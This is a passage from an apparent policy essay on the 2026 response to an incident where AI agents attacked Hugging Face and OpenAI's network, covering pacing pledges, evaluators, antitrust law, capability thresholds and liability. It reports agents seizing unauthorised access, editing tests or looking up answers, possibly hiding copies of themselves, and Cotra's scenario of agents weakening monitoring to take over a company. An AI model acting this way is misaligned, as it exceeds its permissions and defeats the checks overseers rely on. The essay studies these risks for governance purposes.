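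The researchers also agreed with OpenAI to limit their investigation to the agents' behaviour, so it didn't cover how well the company's safeguards worked or how far the security breach extended. Nearly all their data ended on 13 July, but agents kept attacking OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters before the company stopped them on 19 July. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that the public evidence doesn't rule out that some agents left hidden copies of themselves running, though he doubted it.

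Ajeya Cotra, whose 2022 essay described a company racing ahead with only the obvious precautions, was one of the three investigators. Cotra had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, and was surprised to find more than a thousand working on shared projects. In the most typical cases known six months earlier, single agents had edited a test or looked up the answers. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) wrote that, compared with those cases, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure describes how far the agents' behaviour had moved towards what a takeover would require, not the chance that one will happen.

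Cotra expects that by about the end of February 2027, the most capable agents will probably be able to sustain a hidden operation inside an AI company. Such an operation could recruit later models and weaken the company's monitoring until it controlled the company and the development of future AI. Several of these steps are uncertain. The agents in July were trying to pass tests and showed no sign of a plan to gain lasting power, so a takeover would require different goals as well as greater abilities. Even if a takeover is unlikely, agents that put as much effort into deceiving human investigators as the July agents put into passing tests would leave a less obvious trail, and Cotra doubts that people will get another warning this clear in time.

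The attack did fairly well by the tests for a useful warning. AI's responsibility was hard to deny because OpenAI had acknowledged it. The attack surprised even specialists, and there was still time to act. However, it was not very vivid, because nobody was injured and most people had never heard of Hugging Face. It was also easy to blame on one careless company, and some readers of Cotra's essay asked why OpenAI hadn't simply disconnected the test machines from the internet.

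### The response from July to December

The table lists the main joint responses and what each one required.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Who was bound, and to what | Limit on speed or deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | "Pacing the Frontier" statement | Nobody | None |
| 12 September | Amodei's essay and his rivals' endorsements | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promises, to admit outside evaluators | None |
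| 25 September | US–China agreement | Both governments, to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold talks | None |
| 29 September | White House accord | Six companies, without legal force, to adopt four layers of controls and audits | None |
| By 4 December | Bills in Congress | Nobody so far | Several would let the government block dangerous models |

The AI employees' petition quoted earlier, "Pacing the Frontier", came out a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down later, including ways to verify that everyone had done so, but they didn't ask any company to slow down immediately, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Peter Wildeford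 of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, according to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack. When it published its report in August, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, was still on hold, and it called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. But eight days later it released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a generational leap towards AGI. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On the day GPT-6 Astra was released, the sponsors of state laws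 on frontier AI also called the recent incidents a warning shot, in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

On 12 September, Amodei went further than the petition and called for developers to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) attributed his change of mind to the growing role of AI in building its successors and to the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents with the same faults but greater abilities could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the faults of dangerous ones. Now he thought that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

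Amodei proposed three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.

Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal. Sam Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development*. Altman also wrote that progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, and that competition did not justify recklessness. The rivals supported slowing down in principle, but OpenAI and Anthropic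 promised only to admit outside evaluators.

Some of the criticism came from smaller developers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, objected to letting a few powerful companies in one country set the rules while exempt from competition law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Cohere might lose from such rules, but his objection is reasonable, because companies can agree to limit their output to protect their profits as well as the public.

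The next day, President Trump refused to slow down, for the reasons already described, but said some "guardrails" were possible. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, warned that rushed regulation could give China an advantage and told people not to panic. The Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, demanded immediate action, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. Members of Congress had already introduced dozens of AI bills, but Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* on 16 September that the chance to pass one before the November elections was almost gone.

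Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, then agreed at a summit in Washington to set up the channel for AI incidents. Officials had discussed using it to warn each other about AI systems that had escaped control, and to explain when an autonomous system did something that might look like an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. The channel could prevent a war that neither side wants, and it gives the two governments a place to discuss incidents like the one in July. They planned further talks for November. But the agreement did nothing to slow either country's developers. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

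The accord of 29 September went furthest in committing rival companies to the same measures. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia each promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also promised to bring in an external auditor and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

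The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. An auditor can therefore tell a company whether its controls work as intended, but has no agreed standard for judging whether they are strict enough. The companies promised to meet regularly to develop standards, and Amodei called the accord only "a start". The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire their external auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

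Only the bills in Congress would go beyond promises. Soon after the attack, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu said would deal with models that escape their safeguards, as OpenAI's had. By 4 December there were three broader bills, two new that week and one still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, so they could limit deployment. None had passed, and any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

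Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take a two-thirds majority in each chamber. If every member voted and every Democrat was in favour, that could require 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some Republicans support AI regulation, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

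### How much the companies achieved

Six rival companies signed a common set of safety commitments 70 days after OpenAI's disclosure, which was quick compared with the roughly two years governments took to agree on the Montreal Protocol after scientists reported the ozone hole. Outside evaluators could make a later agreement on the pace of AI development easier to keep by detecting the secret progress that undermines pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

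The public didn't grow used to AI failures as quickly as Yudkowsky and Soares feared. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta reported an incident of its own, according to Infosecurity Magazine. These disclosures seem to have increased concern. In November, voters approved more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, though many may have passed for purely local reasons.

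Unlike the Montreal Protocol, however, the developers' accord sets no quantities or dates, and any company can leave it without a penalty. A response at the protocol's two-year pace may also come too late, since Cotra and Amodei both expected much more dangerous agents within a year.

### Why no binding limit followed

The attack may not have made the danger obvious enough. Everybody could see that AI agents had caused it, and each company knew that the others had seen this too. But the attack didn't show how likely a catastrophe was, how soon one might happen or what level of capability would be too dangerous. Trump said that people were raising "things that won't happen". A president who believes that has little reason to impose a limit, even if he accepts every detail of the METR report.

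Economic incentives explain the developers' behaviour better than doubt about the danger does. Amodei, Altman and Musk had all said in public that AI could go disastrously wrong, but they made no binding agreement to slow down. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told companies that were frightened of their unreleased models to slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to The Straits Times. OpenAI and Anthropic later delayed models on their own, but each remained free to speed up again, and neither had any assurance that other developers would slow down.

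The incentives against a joint limit were very strong. About 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and a third of the country's wealth is in those shares, according to Axios. On the day of the accord, OpenAI launched a range of more independent agents and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. In a leaked draft of its prospectus, Anthropic described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

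The companies' choices fit this explanation fairly well. An external auditor costs very little compared with a frontier developer's revenue, and hiring one doesn't send customers to a rival. A limit on capabilities could do real harm to companies and investors if anyone cheated. The companies avoided a costly commitment that would have bound them all, but incentives didn't prevent every expensive form of caution. OpenAI paused training, cancelled a release and put off its stock-market listing, and Altman said it would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions".

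Competition law gave the companies another reason to avoid a joint limit. American companies that agree to slow down could face legal action for restricting competition, and Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a new law or an exemption before working on safety. That is true of audits and of a company's own delays, but a joint limit on output is legally riskier. The companies therefore needed the government's help, which the president had just refused. Their failure to agree on a limit isn't clear evidence that they would have rejected one with government support.

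A third explanation is that the incident did little harm, so a modest response was appropriate. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and wasn't using its monitoring on the tests. It later found that applying the ordinary ChatGPT safeguards to the same kind of task could reduce the models' tendency to attack computer systems by a factor of more than 100. On this view, OpenAI had made a serious engineering mistake, and better monitoring and outside audits were a sensible way to prevent another.

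Whether those measures were proportionate depends on what else the attack revealed. Suppose it showed a 5% chance of the damage Amodei feared, and that this damage would come to $200 billion. The expected loss would be $10 billion, easily enough to justify auditors and monitoring. But that is less than the third-quarter revenue of Anthropic alone, so it wouldn't obviously justify holding back the whole industry for long. If the attack also revealed even a 1% chance of human extinction, Jones's figures would justify a much stronger response.

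The modest response was therefore reasonable for someone who saw only a security failure, but not for someone who shared Cotra's or Amodei's view. The third explanation is hard to separate from the first because both depend on how much danger people thought the attack revealed. Doubt about the danger and rivalry with China probably explain most of Trump's refusal. Competition and the legal obstacles probably explain more of what the developers did, since their leaders had already said they were worried.

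A worse incident would help to show whether doubt or competition is the greater obstacle to a coordinated response. A clearer failure should lead governments to limit the pace of development if doubt is the main obstacle, but it might bring only stricter audits and more alarmed statements while the race continued if competition is. Cotra's warning complicates this test, because the agents in a worse incident may be better at hiding it.

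## Arrangements that let companies and states act on weaker evidence

Developers and governments can decide before an incident how they will respond to it, which affects how strong the evidence must be for them to act. In the game between two companies, pacing could hold on trust alone only if both put the chance of disaster above 40%. If each could be certain of catching the other cheating, an agreement to pace could hold even if both thought disaster was far less likely.

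### Conditional commitments

In a conditional commitment, a developer promises to slow down if its rivals do. This suits an assurance game because it removes the risk of slowing down alone. When the chance of disaster is 50%, a company in the two-company game has an expected payoff of 6 if both slow down, 2.5 if both race and 1 if it slows down alone. With a conditional commitment it gets either 6 or 2.5, so it can sign even if it doesn't trust its rival, as long as it can see whether the rival has slowed down.

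Appeals without such a condition have done badly. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, asked every laboratory to pause large training runs for six months. None did, because none could be confident that the others would follow, according to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

In June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Quartz reported that several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses the offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept", on the grounds that at least one rival will always refuse.

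That objection is strongest if the pledge requires everyone to join. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 80% chance of agreeing. All five will agree only about 33% of the time, but at least four will agree about 74% of the time, so a pledge that needs only four members is much more likely to take effect. It would be worth keeping, though, only if the fifth developer was some way behind or the others could put pressure on it. A conditional offer also reveals which developers refuse, which could help a government decide where to apply pressure.

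A promise can also be conditional on what the technology can do. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) calls promises like those in Anthropic's original safety policy "if-then commitments". If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay if they are not ready. People who disagree about whether such a model is coming soon can still sign. Sceptics may even find it easy to sign, because they don't expect to have to keep the promise. But the developer has to be able to tell when a model has the capability, and Anthropic often couldn't.

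Conditional promises between states work only if both would rather pause. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies a model of a race between two powers to Amodei's September essay. In the case the model calls "Trust", the two powers are in an assurance game, and a conditional promise could help. In another, "Subversion", the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The model implies that greater fear of a catastrophe, rather than having fewer chips, makes the laggard stop sprinting. On that reasoning, sharing evidence about dangerous incidents with Beijing might do more to bring about a joint slowdown than tighter export controls, though the controls would still protect America's lead if no agreement followed.

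### Evaluators inside the companies

Verification lets companies keep an agreement on weaker evidence of danger. In the two-company game with a 30% chance of disaster, each company has an expected payoff of 6 if both pace, but a company that secretly races can expect 7. If evaluators catch it before it gains anything, its rival races too, and its expected payoff falls to 3.5. Cheating is therefore worse than pacing if evaluators catch it more than about 29% of the time. If the chance of disaster is only 10%, they have to catch it more than two-thirds of the time.

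To detect hidden progress, evaluators with employee-like access can watch models during training, follow deployment decisions and talk to staff, according to Anthropic's description in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. An evaluator at Anthropic could, for instance, confirm the day the company resumes pretraining.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that METR's six evaluators have office space and company hardware, and can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators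 have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

Who pays the evaluators also matters. Anthropic is funding the consulting firm Accenture directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, but it accepts free use of their models. Critics still doubt its independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

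In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) argues that evaluators' pay is a problem even without such ties. He expects evaluators on modest salaries to end up applying for jobs at the companies they watch. In his view, if the companies' backers pay evaluators well instead, the evaluators depend on the people they are supposed to check. He compares this to the energy company Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop Enron's fraud. Amodei compares evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines.

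More than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have asked that evaluators have no other significant business with frontier developers and receive no payment that depends on their findings. Anthropic agrees that funding for evaluators should eventually come from a common pool or from governments. Industries can sometimes pay for serious inspections themselves. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) recounts that after the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up and funded a private body that inspects plants and shares the results among them. But those companies already had a government regulator that could shut down their plants.

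It will be harder to place evaluators in a rival country. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance, whereas later treaties capped missiles that satellites could count. Since nobody can tell from outside what a data centre is training, a treaty between America and China might have to start with things that are easier to measure, such as chips and electricity. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested tracking both and raised the idea of an agreed yearly limit on the growth of frontier capabilities.

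### Whether competitors may lawfully agree to pause

American competition law could make a joint pause illegal even if the companies trusted one another and could verify compliance. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they treat some kinds as automatically illegal. The standard example is a deal among competitors to limit output, and a joint pause takes the form of a deal not to develop or sell new products.

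Felstead, a researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains that the legal risk of a pause depends on how it works. In a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The other developers then stop work on similar models until they all meet agreed safety standards. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, it runs little legal risk, but a formal agreement could be automatically illegal. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still keep another's product off the market. The binding promises, inspections and penalties that would keep companies to a pause are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

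Safety might not be an acceptable defence to an antitrust claim. A society of engineers argued to the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work, and the court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Judges might see a catastrophic risk differently, because most of the victims would have had no dealings with the companies. But a company's lawyers also have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages equal to three times the harm.

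The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. In new guidance, the agencies could explain when they would weigh the benefits of a safety pause before deciding whether to condemn it. That would reassure companies about federal prosecutors, but not about state attorneys general or customers, who can also sue. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at specified capabilities, since companies that obey the law are not conspiring.

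If Congress exempted voluntary pauses from antitrust law, it would have to stop companies from using the exemption to fix prices or keep out rivals. The exemption could, for example, cover only pauses that begin after a model fails an outside auditor's test and end on a fixed date. To pass it, members of Congress would only have to accept that companies might one day need to pause together, not that AI is about to become dangerous.

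### A compulsory wait before a model helps build the next one

Amodei's November proposal would make some restraint compulsory. Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it, using it internally, or selling it. Government agencies or licensed evaluators would test models, and a regulator could block training as well as release, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

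The law Amodei proposes would also slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. Amodei says that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on its successor at once, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

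A waiting period for all developers can begin without anyone having to show that a particular model is dangerous. It gives people time to look for faults before the model can pass them on. A company that waited 90 days on its own could lose most of its lead, but if all developers wait, their order should stay roughly the same.

The rule might not slow progress much, since Gould and Bostock expect a 60-day wait to delay superintelligence by only 126 days. Developers could also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which counts as "significantly more capable". A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed the wait. The exemption for safety work is harder to police. Tech Trenches objects that under Anthropic's voluntary rule, the company itself decides which research counts as safety work.

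### Thresholds fixed in advance

Amodei also wants a regulator to stop developers from training or deploying models above set levels of capability until they have adequate safeguards. Suppose developers agree in January not to go beyond a certain score until they have a better way to monitor AI. If a model reaches that score in June, the score is enough reason to stop, and nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous. The developers will have argued about the danger in January, when none of them knew who would have to stop first and no finished product was waiting for release. The limit has to be low enough to leave a margin, but it doesn't have to match the true danger threshold, which nobody knows.

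Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI suggested a measure for such a limit in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). Developers first train a model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over many tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower score is better. The table converts OpenAI's scores on its internal computer code into the typical probability each model gave to the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

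| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | New abilities, in Pachocki's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki therefore wants a common limit that developers promise not to cross until they reach a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring (reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble). Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that he didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should begin. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives a competitive reason for shared standards. In September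 the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories were following comparable standards.

Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity doesn't measure progress after the first stage of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi writes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same score, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 was far more capable. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed GPT-5.2. It would also have encouraged developers to put their effort into the later, unmeasured stages of training.

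Scores are also hard to compare between companies that test on different text or divide it into tokens differently. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, with OpenAI's permission and using the same tokens, and reported a score of 0.819. But companies that share a test have to keep it out of their training data, or a model could score well by memorising it.

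Computing power is easier to measure but may be a worse guide. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that thresholds for training compute can quickly go out of date, partly because a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 operations. Hot Air attacked Anthropic for circulating a draft bill with a threshold of 10^25, which it said was 1% of what today's frontier models use. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. A 10^26 threshold would have missed those models, and one low enough to include them would also cover many weaker models.

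Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers rather than particular models. This avoids redefining which models are covered after every technical advance, but it could miss a small company that makes a breakthrough. Pachocki proposes using perplexity alongside other tests. A combination would be harder to evade than any single test, but it would leave more room for argument when the tests disagree.

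Companies have so far mostly set such thresholds themselves. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, argue that governments, academics and civil society should help set and oversee them, because everybody bears the risk. Enforcement is also unsettled. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei wants a regulator to enforce the limits, while OpenAI has not explained what role government would play or what would happen to a company that broke them.

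### Liability, insurance and incident reports

Liability gives a company a reason to count the harm it does to others, but only up to the company's own value. Suppose a developer worth $1.5 trillion can spend $5 billion to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. The precaution saves the world $10 billion on average, but it saves the developer's shareholders only $1.5 billion. That is less than it costs, so they would be better off skipping it.

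Compulsory insurance would make a developer pay for risk before anything went wrong. If the developer had to insure against the first $100 billion of damage, and the insurer put the annual chance of disaster at one in a thousand, the premium would be at least $100 million a year. The insurer would want to inspect the developer's precautions and could charge less for better ones. But insurers have no record from which to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and none could pay for $10 trillion of damage. The Price-Anderson Act deals with part of this problem for nuclear power by requiring American reactor operators to carry insurance and share the cost of a large accident, but it also caps what they owe.

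Under Amodei's proposal, quoted in TheZvi, a careless company would still be liable even if it had obeyed every safety rule. Preventive rules matter most where the damage would exceed what anyone could pay, while liability is better suited to smaller harms that legislators didn't foresee.

Reporting incidents can also damage a company's reputation. A developer that admits its failures while its rivals hide theirs may lose customers. If all developers have to report, customers and regulators can compare them, and each company learns that the others have seen the same warning. Freedom Bunker reported that when Britain's AI Security Institute tested AI agents in late July, it recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. The number of runs is as important as the number of failures, because a company that tests more will usually find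 more failures.

A law could also specify in advance what must happen after an incident is reported. For example, it could require developers to pause a type of training after a second incident with the same cause, without waiting for experts to agree on how likely a catastrophe is. Regulators similarly grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after a second crash. Companies might respond to such a law by looking less hard for incidents or describing them as unrelated. TheZvi notes that Anthropic has already written one safety document to satisfy California's law and kept another as its main policy. Embedded evaluators could make this kind of evasion harder.

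### Who should set the pace

Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but shouldn't be trusted with so much influence over the rules. In his view, all of Amodei's September proposals would benefit Anthropic, which could revise them once they became inconvenient. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, who argues that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit (regulatory capture). The American Conservative warns that costly rules could crush new companies and leave a cartel of established ones.

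The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture, according to UA.News. Capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are mostly wary of the industry. The main proposals would also restrict the leading companies. A 60-day wait is more than four times as long as Anthropic's self-imposed wait, and it would not apply to a start-up with a model well below the frontier. The risk of capture is greater in details such as who licenses the evaluators and where the threshold is set. Instead of rejecting the whole idea because Anthropic supports it, legislators can reduce that risk by setting the threshold high enough to spare small companies and by paying evaluators with public money.

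Another worry is that the regulator would become too powerful. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could switch it off. A government could use its power over training to reward friendly companies or take control of the technology. But the Trump administration has already shown that it can stop a model with 90 minutes' notice. Amodei's law would make the regulator follow a defined procedure, which could give companies more protection than they have now.

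Delaying advanced AI could also lead to more deaths. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 15 million every 90 days. If advanced AI would eventually prevent all those deaths, and a 90-day wait delayed it by the full 90 days, about 15 million more people would die. That is 0.19% of the world's population, so the wait would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.2 percentage points. This calculation overstates the benefit of AI, since no medicine could prevent every death, but there is no case for waiting if it doesn't reduce the danger.

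Finally, a law that binds only American companies might let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead. Freedom Bunker points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November, is only 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. In September, 33 researchers from Chinese companies and universities published a plan for AI that improves itself. Amodei replies that America has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions and can slow China with export controls. If Chinese models still lag by about seven months on average, as Epoch AI estimated in January, a 126-day delay would use up a little over half of that lead. If Chinese developers have already caught up, they would gain from the whole delay, and American companies would have good reason to insist that China accept the same wait.
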